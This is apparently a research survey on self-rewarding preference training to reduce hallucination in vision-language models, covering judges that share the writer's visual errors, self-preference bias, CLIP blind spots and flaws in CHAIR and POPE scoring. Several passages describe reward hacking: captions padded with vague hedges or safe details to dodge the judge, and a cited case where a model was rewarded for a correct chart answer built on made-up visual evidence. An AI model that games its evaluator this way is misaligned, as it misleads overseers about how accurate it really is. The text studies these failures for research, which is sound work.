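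On *CAPability*, a benchmark of detailed captioning, the starting model had an average F1 of 69.5. Training on single scores lowered it to 67.9 with a reference caption and 65.8 without one, while the relative reward raised it to 71.5. The actor-only reward left it almost unchanged, at 69.3. For the number of objects, the relative reward raised F1 from 44.1 to 49.8, while single scores without a reference lowered it to 31.1. A strong judge can therefore give a poor training signal if it has to rate a long caption with a single number.

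The severity weights control the balance between hallucinations and missing facts. Using the relative reward, the table shows the average number of each per caption on 160 images with human reference captions.

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Stronger penalties for serious errors reduced hallucinations, but the captions left out more.

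Separating the errors does not prevent reward hacking. *ClaimDiff-RL* warns that a model could repeat safe details, adapt to the judge's preferences or use vague phrases that are difficult to call false. To discourage phrases such as "possibly" and "a bus or a truck", the researchers allow about one per 90 words and multiply the reward by $e^{-0.1}$ for each extra one. A 180-word caption with five such phrases keeps about 74% of its reward. With this penalty, captions contained 0.89 such phrases per 100 words, compared with 1.75 without it. But the program counts phrases without using the image, so it can also penalize honest uncertainty about a blurred or distant object.

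Gemini also did the counting for the 160-image test, so the test is a less independent measure of the improvement. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct. The researchers also compared its counts with those of GPT-5.2. For hallucinations, the rank correlation was 0.65 on captions from the starting model but only about 0.45 on captions from the models trained with ClaimDiff-RL. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors were subtler and harder to judge. Another possibility is that training against Gemini removed the errors it could detect and left those it tends to miss.

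## When the judge makes the same visual error as the writer

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and judges the responses, so the judge may miss the same errors that the writer makes. Such shared perceptual errors are common, at least before training. In tests by Wang and Lai, models affirmed 38% to 56% of their own hallucinated objects.

### How a pair can reward a hallucination

Suppose a street photograph shows a bus but no traffic light, parking meter or bench. The model writes two descriptions, then checks the objects mentioned in each and deducts a point for every one it says is absent. It wrongly says that the traffic light and parking meter are present, but correctly says that the bench is absent.

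| Description | Errors the judge denies | Errors the judge affirms | Score | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A bus waits at a traffic light beside a parking meter." | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "A bus drives past a bench." | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first description becomes the chosen response even though it has twice as many errors, and DPO makes "traffic light" and "parking meter" more probable in this scene. A hallucination that the judge affirms never lowers the description's score. DPO reinforces it whenever that description wins because the other contains an error the judge can detect.

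Some scores favor the description with the hallucination even when the other description has no errors. If the score is the average probability of "yes" and a real bus gets 0.90, adding a hallucinated traffic light that gets 0.95 raises the average to 0.925.

Training can also make a shared error less common by accident. If the description with the traffic light had also mentioned the bench, it might have lost, and training would have made the traffic light less probable. Long descriptions tend to contain more errors of both kinds, so training against the errors that the judge rejects may also remove some that it accepts. If both descriptions mention the traffic light, its effects on the loss largely cancel. The objection therefore implies only that the judge's verdict does not penalize shared errors, not that they all become more common.

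### One round in numbers

In this invented example, a model's descriptions contain 100 hallucinations, and the judge labels 50 of them false and the other 50 true. Training removes 40 of those labeled false and none of those labeled true, so 60 remain. The table continues the example for two more rounds, each removing 80% of the remaining hallucinations that the judge labels false.

| Rounds | Denied | Affirmed | Total | Share affirmed |
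|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 52 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 50 | 50.4 | 99% |

The first round reduces the total number of hallucinations by 40%. But the judge now misses five out of six of the remaining hallucinations, which leaves little for the next round to correct. An evaluation with the same judge would show a fall from 50 to 10, an 80% reduction instead of the true 40%.

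A CHAIR score can fall while shared errors become more frequent, even though CHAIR is an independent measure. If the first round had increased the affirmed hallucinations from 50 to 60, for example, the total would still have fallen to 70.

The shrinking gains in the table resemble those of CSR on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where most of the improvement came in the first round. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the model gradually converging. It might converge because the judge is running out of errors it can detect, but their results cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

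### Misreading the image or following the text

A judge may approve a false description because it misreads the image. It may also read the image correctly when asked directly, yet follow the description's wording in its verdict. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured these two errors separately in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*.

One experiment paired correct responses with versions that contained a visual error, such as a wrong colour, count or position, but kept the rest of the reasoning plausible. The judge had to rank the correct response higher and answer a direct question about the image. If it got both wrong, the error was attributed to misperception. If it answered the question correctly but ranked the responses wrongly, the error was attributed to anchoring on the text.

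| Judge | Misperception | Anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| The same judge after their training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors came from anchoring. In these cases, the model could answer the direct question correctly, so asking that question separately might have led to the right verdict. At best, this would reduce its error rate from 30.5% to about 14%. The gain would probably be smaller, because the model may also have misread the image in some comparisons it happened to rank correctly.

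The split is approximate for other reasons too. A judge can guess the answer to a direct question, which would make anchoring look more common than it is. Tied scores also count as errors under the printed definition, although many self-rewarding methods would discard those pairs. Finally, the judges were not scoring their own descriptions. If they had been, misperception might have accounted for more of the errors, because the same misreading could have produced the false description.

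In another test, the untrained judges identified the better response more than 80% of the time when the worse one had both faulty reasoning and a visual error, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can reject faulty reasoning without checking the image, so a high score on ordinary comparisons can overstate how well it checks visual facts. Comparisons with only visual errors are more relevant to hallucination because image descriptions contain little reasoning.

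Park and colleagues then trained Flex-Judge on about 3,000 examples, each with a correct response, a version with a visual error, and a version with errors in both perception and reasoning. The judge received a reward of 1 for ranking all three correctly, 2/3 if it swapped two adjacent responses, and less for a worse order. Training reduced anchoring errors by 46% and misperception errors by 29%. It therefore did more to make the judge use what it could already perceive than to improve its perception.

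The gain on ordinary comparisons was much smaller. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training examples, agreement with human preferences (excluding ties) rose from 0.623 to 0.641 after training on general preference pairs, and to 0.648 with the visual perturbations and the ranking reward. Most of that improvement came from the general preference pairs. The method also used proprietary models to generate its training signal, so it is not evidence that a model can correct its own judging without help.

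### Preference for a model's own captions

A model may give its own captions high scores because they are good. To separate preference from quality, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions as well as their own in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Each model scored every caption twice, once with human reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

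Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to the captions of writer $i$. The researchers standardized these averages in two steps:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\text{std}_i(\Phi_{ij})} \qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\text{std}_j(z_{ij})}$$

The first step compares each judge's scores across all writers, which removes differences in strictness. The second compares all judges' scores for the same writer, which removes differences in quality. The self-preference score, $\tilde\Phi_{ii}$, is a model's score for its own captions relative to the other judges' scores for them. For example, if the 12 scores for one writer have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 after the first step, and the writer's score for itself is 1.3, its self-preference score is (1.3 − 0.5)/0.4 = 2. Better captions would raise the other judges'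 scores too, so quality alone does not produce a high self-preference score.

All 12 models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without references. Without references, which is closer to most self-rewarding methods, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B-D to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o scored 1.08 and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 1.26. The highest possible score with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B's judgment of its own captions was a clear outlier. Its bias was not necessarily large in absolute terms, because the scale measures how unusual a judgment is, and a small difference can give a high score if the other judges agree closely.

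In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most of the other models gave this caption less than their own average score. Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with an average of 0.761 for its own captions. This single case, which the researchers chose as an illustration, is consistent with a shared perceptual error.

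A model's general preference for its own writing cancels out when it compares two of its own descriptions, but the suspected cause of that preference could still bias the comparison. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models favour text to which they assign a high probability, and suggest that vision-language models do the same. If so, a model would favour the more predictable of its two descriptions, even when only the language prior makes it predictable. Koyama and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

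Using a different model as the judge does not guarantee independence. Among four models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 verdicts on one another's captions were more favourable than average. LLaVA-1.5-13B favoured two later models from its own family, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the part of the model that connects the image encoder to the language model. This is a reason for caution about RLAIF-V, which used a large LLaVA-NeXT model to judge LLaVA-1.5's responses. However, human evaluators also found far fewer hallucinations after that training, so any family bias did not prevent a real improvement.

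The study measures quality by the average verdict of the 12 models, so if most of them make the same visual error, captions containing it will score well. The method can detect an error that one model or family favours, but not one that nearly all of them share.

### Whether CLIP is an independent check

The CLIP score in CSR may not be independent of the model, because Zhou and colleagues matched its image encoder to the one in LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's ViT-L for 336-by-336-pixel images. If that encoder loses a visual detail, the loss affects both the model's response and the CLIP score meant to correct it.

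In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for details of this kind by searching two large image collections for pairs with nearly identical CLIP embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different DINOv2 embeddings (below 0.6). DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without any text. They inspected these "CLIP-blind" pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

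People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below 25% on pairs. GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing but far worse than people.

The researchers then grouped the differences into nine types and tested CLIP models directly, with 15 pairs of images and texts for each type. The OpenAI model with the same encoder type and resolution as LLaVA-1.5 matched both images to the right texts in 20.0% of pairs. It got none of the 15 orientation pairs right and only one of the 15 position pairs. The best of the ten CLIP-type models reached 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object.

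Across the nine types, CLIP's accuracy correlated with LLaVA-1.5's at above 0.7. This supports a shared weakness, but with only nine points, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers also selected the images because CLIP confused them, so these scores do not measure how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs.

An encoder may still preserve the detail that distinguishes two images when their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Two vectors of length 1 with this similarity are about 0.32 apart. CLIP scores for competing sentences can differ by only a few hundredths, so a model that used this difference well could have enough to tell the images apart.

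*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) argues that vision-language models can perceive more than CLIP even with the same encoder. One experiment used M3ID, which strengthens the image's influence by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. With M3ID, LLaVA-1.5-7B performed about as well as a version with DINOv2 features added to its CLIP features, so some of the failures must arise after the encoder. The paper also found cases where CLIP did better than vision-language models, and suggests that CLIP learns more rare concepts from its web data. The two systems can therefore share an encoder but have different weaknesses, and a CLIP score may still correct some of the model's errors.

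OHD-Caps, from *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024), tests for hallucination more directly. Its developers identify the objects in an image, choose others that are absent, and have GPT either add the absent objects to a correct caption or delete real ones from it. CLIP passes if it scores the original caption highest.

*Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) used this test to compare the plain CLIP score with F-CLIPScore, a finer-grained version that first parses the caption. F-CLIPScore improved accuracy by up to 39.6% with the same ViT-L encoder and no further training, so the image vector must have contained information about the objects that the plain score didn't use. F-CLIPScore still trailed CLIP models trained for the task by 21.8% to 38.6%. The plain score in CSR therefore looks like a weak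 check on invented objects, but the shared encoder is probably not the main reason. The encoder may well be the limiting factor for some judgments of count, orientation or position, however.

### Correcting the judge with the same model

The remedy that takes the least compute is the self-check, which asks the judge about an object without showing it the description. Park and colleagues found that anchoring on the description was the more common type of error, which supports this remedy. But the self-check cannot correct an error if the judge still misreads the image without the description.

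A judge that answers short questions may still have the habits that cause hallucinations. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) asked models yes/no questions about altered versions of images from their own training data, and the models consistently struggled. The paper traces most of this training bias to the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for words. The answer to a short question passes through the same layer as a long description, so it can have the same bias. A judge tested only on familiar, unaltered images may therefore appear more reliable than it is.

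If the bias arises mainly in the last layer, the earlier layers may contain a better answer. Results from Wang and Lai's hidden-state classifier are consistent with this. The self-check is less reliable at ordering objects with similar probabilities of "yes", and adding the hidden states raised AUROC among these objects to between 0.65 and 0.86. However, it changed the decision for only 4.5% to 10.6% of all objects. The most useful signals also varied by model. Drift away from the image features had an AUROC of 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 0.51, close to chance, on Qwen3-VL-8B. Novelty had an AUROC of 0.53 on LLaVA and 0.71 on Qwen.

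Wang and Lai used the classifier to filter text and never trained the vision-language model against it. Such training could change the model's hidden states, and the classifier might then no longer recognize the same errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with external judges, which often become less reliable as the model they score changes. A hidden-state judge would at least need regular retraining and testing on new outputs.

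Another option is to create errors rather than detect them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) presents APASI, in which the model inserts hallucinations into its own response, and the altered version becomes the rejected response. The insertions imitate common hallucinations, such as mentions of objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Because the errors are added deliberately, the method doesn't need a judge to decide which version is worse. Park and colleagues rely on a similar advantage, noting that models are better at writing subtle visual errors on request than at detecting them.

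This avoids the street example's problem of rewarding a shared error. If the original already mentions a traffic light, the altered version probably does too, and most of the effect cancels, but the error also remains uncorrected. Training will also penalize a true statement if the model "invents" an object that is in the photograph but that it failed to recognize.

### Bringing in other judges

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges affirms 40% of hallucinations and wrongly denies 5% of real objects. If their errors are independent and the program rejects an object when at least two judges deny it, it will miss about 9% of hallucinations and reject about 2% of real objects. If all five judges make identical errors, the rates remain at 40% and 5%. Real judges will fall in between, and the preferences within the Qwen and LLaVA families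 are a reason to choose models with different origins.

Koyama and colleagues tested an ensemble called POMMS. Their preferred version combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. These models had self-preference scores between 1.05 and 3.03, while the ensemble's scores for their captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67.

The ensemble agreed with human judgments about as well as GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation was 56.4 on one dataset, compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o, and 59.0 on another, compared with 61.5. It therefore reduced favouritism without clearly improving accuracy. It is also expensive to run, and the researchers fitted its weights on 26,382 examples with human judgments. A training loop that used the ensemble would no longer be training a model on its own verdicts.

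A different image encoder could address errors that come from CLIP. DINOv2 cannot replace CLIP in CSR's score because it has no text encoder, but a vision-language model can use its features. Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2 and CLIP features in different proportions. More DINOv2 improved answers about visual details but made the model worse at following instructions, especially once DINOv2 supplied 87.5% of the mixture. When they alternated features from the two encoders instead, the visual answers improved without this loss. If the improved model both writes and judges, it should make fewer errors, but the writer and judge will still share those that remain. A separate judge with a different encoder would provide a more independent check.

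Human labels are independent in the most useful sense, because people can recognize that a traffic light is missing regardless of the model's encoder or training data. A small number of labels can show whether the judge is good enough, even if labelling a whole training set would cost too much. If people identify 200 hallucinations and the judge affirms half of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, small enough to detect a rise from 50% to 83% like the one in the invented example. Labels may be less valuable for training a hidden-state classifier. Wang and Lai's classifier, trained without labels, achieved 90% to 94% of the performance of a similar one trained with them.

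### Is there evidence that training entrenches visual errors?

No published study appears to show directly that self-rewarded training made a vision-language model's visual errors more frequent or harder to correct. The conditions for this exist, but it is unclear how often preference pairs that reinforce an error shared by the writer and the judge outnumber pairs that remove one by accident.

The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with other kinds of reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, with different rewards and algorithms. In one example, a model received a high reward for correctly answering a question about a chart, although it had made up the visual evidence. Training can therefore reward false visual claims when the reward does not depend on whether they are true. But that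 reward was for the final answer, while a self-judge checks the description and fails only where its own perception or judgement fails.

Reported drops in CHAIR and in human counts of hallucinations are evidence against a large, general entrenchment of visual errors, since neither measure depends on the model's own verdict. Errors that the judge affirms could still have increased by a smaller amount. CSR would be a good place to look for this because it uses the same images and prompts in every round, so a false description that scores well once may win again and be reinforced repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues did not test for this.

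To test whether preference training makes the shared errors more common, researchers could keep a copy of the model from before preference training and ask it about every hallucinated object in the descriptions written before and after. They would need to compare the number of objects it affirms and not just the share, since the share would rise even if training only removed the other errors. Comparing the results with those of a second model, trained on the same pairs but with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random, would show how much of any change came from the judge's verdicts. For COCO objects, the test would require no new human labels, since CHAIR already identifies the hallucinations and the self-check adds only one question for each.

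## How far the reported reductions hold up

Independent counts such as CHAIR fell after most of the preference training described so far, which is the main evidence that self-rewarding works. In the table of results, the CHAIR_S column includes the matching figure from Object HalBench, the POPE column gives the change in points, and coverage is the AMBER score.

| Model | Method | Source of the score | Labels or outside data | CHAIR_S | POPE | Coverage | Length |
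|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | GPT-4V | GPT-4V ratings | 48.8 → 40.3 | −2.18 | – | – |
| | Human preferences | People | Human comparisons | 48.8 → 38.7 | −4.40 | – | – |
| | POVID | GPT-4V adds errors | Existing answers | 48.8 → 35.2 | +1.00 | – | – |
| | RLHF-V | People | Human corrections | 48.8 → 29.7 | +0.30 | – | – |
| | Self-rewarding (CSR paper) | The model | None | 48.8 → 24.0 | +0.98 | – | – |
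| | CSR | CLIP and the model | None | 48.8 → 21.0 | +1.11 | 51.8 → 45.0 | −6% |
| | SIMA | The model | Reference answers | 50.8 → 40.9 | – | 51.8 → 47.4 | – |
| | Self-rewarding (OSCAR paper) | The model | None stated | 49.0 → 38.4 | +0.06 | 49.6 → 48.2 | – |
| | OSCAR | The model and a gate | COCO labels | 49.0 → 27.6 | +0.35 | 49.6 → 45.7 | – |
| | RLAIF-V | A 34B model | None | 54.5 → 10.5 | – | 51.8 → 50.2 | – |
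| | Han and colleagues | The model | GPT-4 extracts some claims | 53.6 → 4.7 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Self-rewarding (CSR paper) | The model | None | 48.3 → 37.0 | +0.68 | – | – |
| | CSR | CLIP and the model | None | 48.3 → 28.0 | +1.40 | – | +20% |
| | Self-rewarding (OSCAR paper) | The model | None stated | 44.8 → 35.2 | +0.11 | 50.9 → 48.3 | – |
| | OSCAR | The model and a gate | COCO labels | 44.8 → 5.4 | +0.59 | 50.9 → 47.6 | – |
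| Vila-7B | CSR | CLIP and the model | None | 31.0 → 28.0 | +1.81 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Han and colleagues | The model | GPT-4 extracts some claims | 15.1 → 11.5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | SARGO | A program | Object labels and captions | 55.0 → 34.7 | – | 74.2 → 76.2 | – |

The figures for the first four methods come from Zhou and colleagues, who ran one round of DPO on VLFeedback and one on the human preferences. Tan and colleagues measured the coverage of CSR, SIMA and RLAIF-V.

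### Comparing numbers from different papers

The starting CHAIR_S score for LLaVA-1.5-7B ranges from 48.8 to 54.5 in the table, but the POVID paper reports 66.8. Zhou and colleagues credit most of their baseline figures to that paper. Their POPE score for VLFeedback is identical to the one in the POVID paper, but their CHAIR_S scores differ, presumably because someone measured CHAIR again with different settings. VLFeedback reduces CHAIR_S by 16% and 17% in the two papers, so percentage reductions seem more comparable between papers than raw scores.

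Software versions can also affect the scores. Wang and Lai had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and compared the results with captions another team had published from the same model. They used the same prompt and always took the most probable token, yet only 20 of the 500 captions matched word for word. They attribute this to newer software versions. CHAIR_S barely changed (50.2 compared with 50.0), but CHAIR_I was 13.9 instead of 15.4. Their program reproduced the published scores when they ran it on the published captions, so the counting was not the cause. A CHAIR_I gap of one or two points between two papers is therefore very weak evidence that one model hallucinates less than the other.

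The POPE scores are labelled inconsistently. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores of 86.22 for OSCAR and 86.90 for POVID, but the CSR paper lists the same 86.90 for POVID as accuracy. For the untrained 7B model, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.90 and an F1 of 84.29, so mixing the two measures can create or hide a difference larger than most of the gains in the table.

I would not yet conclude from the top of the table that a model learns more from its own verdicts than from those of people or GPT-4V, because the methods differ in who wrote the responses as well as in who judged them.

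RLAIF-V had an outside judge evaluate the model's own responses. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the resulting model hallucinated about as often on AMBER as CSR's model did and covered more objects. Training on the model's own text may therefore matter more than having the model judge it.

### Two baselines called "self-rewarding"

After plain self-rewarding training, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR_S of 24.0 in the CSR paper and 38.4 in the OSCAR paper. The scores before training were almost identical, and both teams took their images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, so the difference must come mostly from the training.

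The two baselines have little in common except their name. In the CSR paper, the model chose between two whole responses, while in the OSCAR paper it checked sentences for objects that weren't in the image. The OSCAR version did much worse on CHAIR, even though CHAIR counts the same kind of error that the model was checking for.

The relative drops suggest that 24.0 is the unusual result:

| Training | Drop in CHAIR_S |
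|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, 7B (CSR paper) | 51% |
| Self-rewarding, 13B (CSR paper) | 23% |
| Self-rewarding, 7B (OSCAR paper) | 22% |
| Self-rewarding, 13B (OSCAR paper) | 21% |
| SIMA, 7B | 19% |

SIMA is the closest match to the CSR baseline, since the model also chooses between two of its own responses. CHAIR_S fell by only 19%, even though SIMA's critic had a reference answer. More rounds of training could explain part of the gap.

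A change in style could also explain some of the reduction. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption for a photograph of a city bus mentions the bus, a building, several cars, three people and a traffic light. After plain self-rewarding, the caption mentions the bus, a truck and some people, and its last three sentences are about the bustle of the city and the importance of public transport. Such sentences name few objects that could be wrong. This is only one example, and Zhou and colleagues report neither coverage nor length for the baseline, so the paper doesn't show how common this pattern is.

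The choice of baseline changes the conclusions. CSR beats the 24.0 baseline by 3 points but would beat the 38.4 baseline by 17. OSCAR beats its own baseline by about 11 points, but its final score of 27.6 is worse than the plain self-rewarding result in the CSR paper.

### Whether the models see better

CSR cut CHAIR_S by more than half on the 7B model, while POPE accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The gap between the two results was even wider for OSCAR on the 13B model. These results suggest that training changes the models' written output more than their ability to recognize what is in an image. Wang and Lai's filter shows that this is possible, since it removed most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinations without changing any POPE answers.

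The CSR scores allow a closer look. Half of the POPE questions concern objects that are present. Let $r$ be the share of present objects that the model affirms and $f$ the share of absent objects that it affirms. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + 1 - f}{2} \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

Zhou and colleagues report both scores, so we can solve for $r$ and $f$. The results are approximate because the published scores seem to be averages over several sets of questions.

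| Model | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.7% | 3.9% |
| After three rounds of CSR | 79.3% | 5.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| After three rounds of CSR | 80.1% | 5.5% |

The 7B model invented far fewer objects in its captions but became slightly more likely to say yes when asked about an absent object. Its POPE score rose because it said yes to more of the objects that were present. It may have become better at recognizing objects, or just more inclined to say yes. The 13B model became better at rejecting absent objects, so a greater inclination to say yes fits the 7B model's results better than the 13B model's.

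POPE scores may also have changed little because the test has little room left for improvement. Chen and colleagues report a POPE score of 88.91 for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 3 points above LLaVA-1.5-7B, although Qwen3-VL-8B is a much stronger model. A one-point gain is a third of that difference.

OSCAR's scores on AMBER's yes/no questions rose more. Some of these questions concern attributes and contact between objects, which OSCAR's rewards barely cover, so the gain is hard to explain by the model mentioning less. It could still come from a change in how often the model answers "yes". Before training, the 13B model scored lower than the 7B model, which hints at a bias in its answers that training could correct without any change in perception. The paper does not give the share of "yes" answers before and after training, which would settle this.

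Other visual tests in the CSR paper point to a small effect. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, the 7B model rose from 62.0 to 62.3. Its perception score on the MME benchmark rose by less than 1%. Accuracy on VizWiz, which uses photographs and questions from blind people, rose by 4.1 points. But every other preference method in that comparison also improved accuracy on VizWiz, by 1.7 to 4.2 points, so this gain is not specific to the visual reward.

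Zhou and colleagues also show attention maps in which the model trained with CSR gives more weight to parts of the image. The maps come from a single photograph, and a model can attend more to an image and still misread it.

Most of the drop in CHAIR probably comes from a change in what the models mention. A small improvement in perception is also plausible, especially for the 13B models.

### Coverage and length

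CSR lowered CHAIR_I from 14.9 to 6.0 on the 7B model. Dropping real and invented objects at the same rate would have left CHAIR_I unchanged, so the model must have dropped a larger share of the invented objects than of the real ones. It may have become better at judging which objects to leave out, or it may only have ended its captions earlier, which would also lower CHAIR_I because hallucinations cluster near the end.

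OSCAR lowered AMBER coverage on the 7B model from 49.6 to 45.7, so the model correctly mentioned about 8% fewer objects. Almost all of that drop came in the first round, when coverage fell to 46.0 and the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 22.1%. Two more rounds lowered that share to 17.2%, while coverage fell by only 0.3 points. On the 13B model, coverage fell from 50.9 to 45.8 in the first round and then recovered to 48.7 in the second, while hallucination kept falling. Mentioning fewer objects may explain part of the first-round drop in hallucination, but it cannot explain the later drops.

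Caption length is a poor measure of coverage. With CSR, the 7B model's captions became 6% shorter on COCO, but its coverage on AMBER fell by 13%. These figures come from different images, so they need not match, but the bus captions show that a caption can mention fewer objects without getting shorter. Shorter captions cannot explain CSR's result on the 13B model, because that model's captions became longer.

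### What CHAIR miscounts

The CHAIR program matches words against a fixed list, and some matches do not refer to objects. It counts "an orange cat" as a mention of the fruit. It reduces "seated" to "seat", which it treats as a chair, and "tied" to "tie". It also counts "no dog" as a mention of a dog.

Wang and Lai wrote rules to find such cases. In Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO images, the rules removed 127 of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR had counted. Of these, 80 were "orange" used as a colour, 44 were verbs or other words that were not nouns, 2 were negations, and 1 fitted none of these groups. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge each of the remaining 313 against the image in two separate passes, without telling it which method had produced the caption.

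| What CHAIR had counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Colour, verb, negation or similar | 127 |
| Word used in another sense, such as the "vessel" in "vessel sink", counted as a boat | 114 |
| Object present but missing from the labels | 33 |
| Borderline category | 41 |
| Unclear, or other disagreement between the passes | 26 |
| Absent according to one pass | 41 |
| Absent according to both passes | 58 |

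Only 58 of the 440 counted hallucinations (13%) passed the strictest check. That figure is rough, because the judge was a model and its two passes agreed on 82% of the items. It may also be too low, since both passes had to agree. But even the more generous count of 99 is less than a quarter of the total.

The miscounts also limit how far CHAIR_S can fall. With Wang and Lai's strictest filter, Qwen3-VL-8B still had a CHAIR_S of 24.4, and 123 of the 137 remaining hallucinations were miscounts under the same rules. Neither CHAIR_S nor its percentage drop reliably shows how much such a model still hallucinates. Training could also lower the score by making captions shorter or less colourful.

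For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rules removed only 9 of 431 counted hallucinations, so these miscounts hardly affect most of the table. LLaVA's captions averaged 92 words, compared with 318 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and rarely included "orange" or "seated". Wang and Lai did not repeat the image check for LLaVA, so the number of real objects missing from the labels is unknown for that model.

### Objects outside the list

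CHAIR also misses any invented object outside its 80 categories. In one kitchen scene, Qwen3-VL-8B described a small appliance as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". Wang and Lai's filter rejected the toaster, and the model wrote "blender" instead. The image contains no coffee maker or blender, but CHAIR has no category for either, so its count of invented objects fell from one to zero even though the caption still contained two wrong guesses.

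A small test on LLaVA-1.5-7B shows how much the choice of what to check can matter. A judge checked every noun in the captions of 100 AMBER images, while the filter checked only the objects on AMBER's list.

| Share of objects refused | Listed hallucinations | Unlisted hallucinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57 | 18 | 75 |
| 30% | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 40% | 3 | 33 | 36 |

Listed hallucinations fell by 93% at the first setting, but total hallucinations fell by only 61%. The stricter setting made the total slightly worse. The numbers are small, and the filter edits text without training the model. Still, OSCAR's gate also penalizes only listed objects, so training with it could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues did not measure unlisted objects.

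### Training and testing on COCO

LLaVA's instruction data and CHAIR both use COCO photographs. Zhou and colleagues tested on 500 images from the validation set but do not report checking whether any of them also appeared in training. Some may have, because the 2017 edition of COCO moved most of the 2014 validation images into its training set.

Overlap of this kind probably affects the absolute scores more than the reductions, since the baseline LLaVA-1.5 had also learned from COCO images. Wang and Lai provide some evidence on this. They had used 79 images from the 500-image list that several papers share for their own setup, development or design, so they drew a new test set with only 7 images in common. At a refusal rate of 30%, their method lowered CHAIR_S by 65% on the shared list and by 68% on the new set. The method used few images and no gradient updates to the model, so the result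 may not hold for methods that train the model.

The wider concern is that a method learns COCO's scene types and 80 categories. AMBER has its own object lists, so it is a useful check. The table compares the drop in CHAIR_S with the drop in the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Method | Drop in CHAIR_S | Drop on AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| CSR, 7B | 57% | 52% |
| OSCAR, 7B | 44% | 45% |
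| OSCAR, 13B | 88% | 74% |
| RLAIF-V, 7B | 81% | 54% |
| Han and colleagues, 7B | 91% | 72% |

The 7B results for CSR and OSCAR carry over almost completely. The largest drops shrink but remain large. The AMBER figure for CSR is also independent, because Tan and colleagues tested the released model themselves. Their test confirms how one trained model behaves, but doesn't show that another team would get the same result by repeating the training.

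### Newer models

Most of these results are for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, but newer models still hallucinate. In Wang and Lai's tests on AMBER, 60.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 36.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The main reason is that Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions were longer, at 296 tokens compared with 97. On average, the two models hallucinated nearly the same share of the objects they mentioned, 7.6% and 7.7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B covered 74.5% of the objects in the images, compared with 51.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

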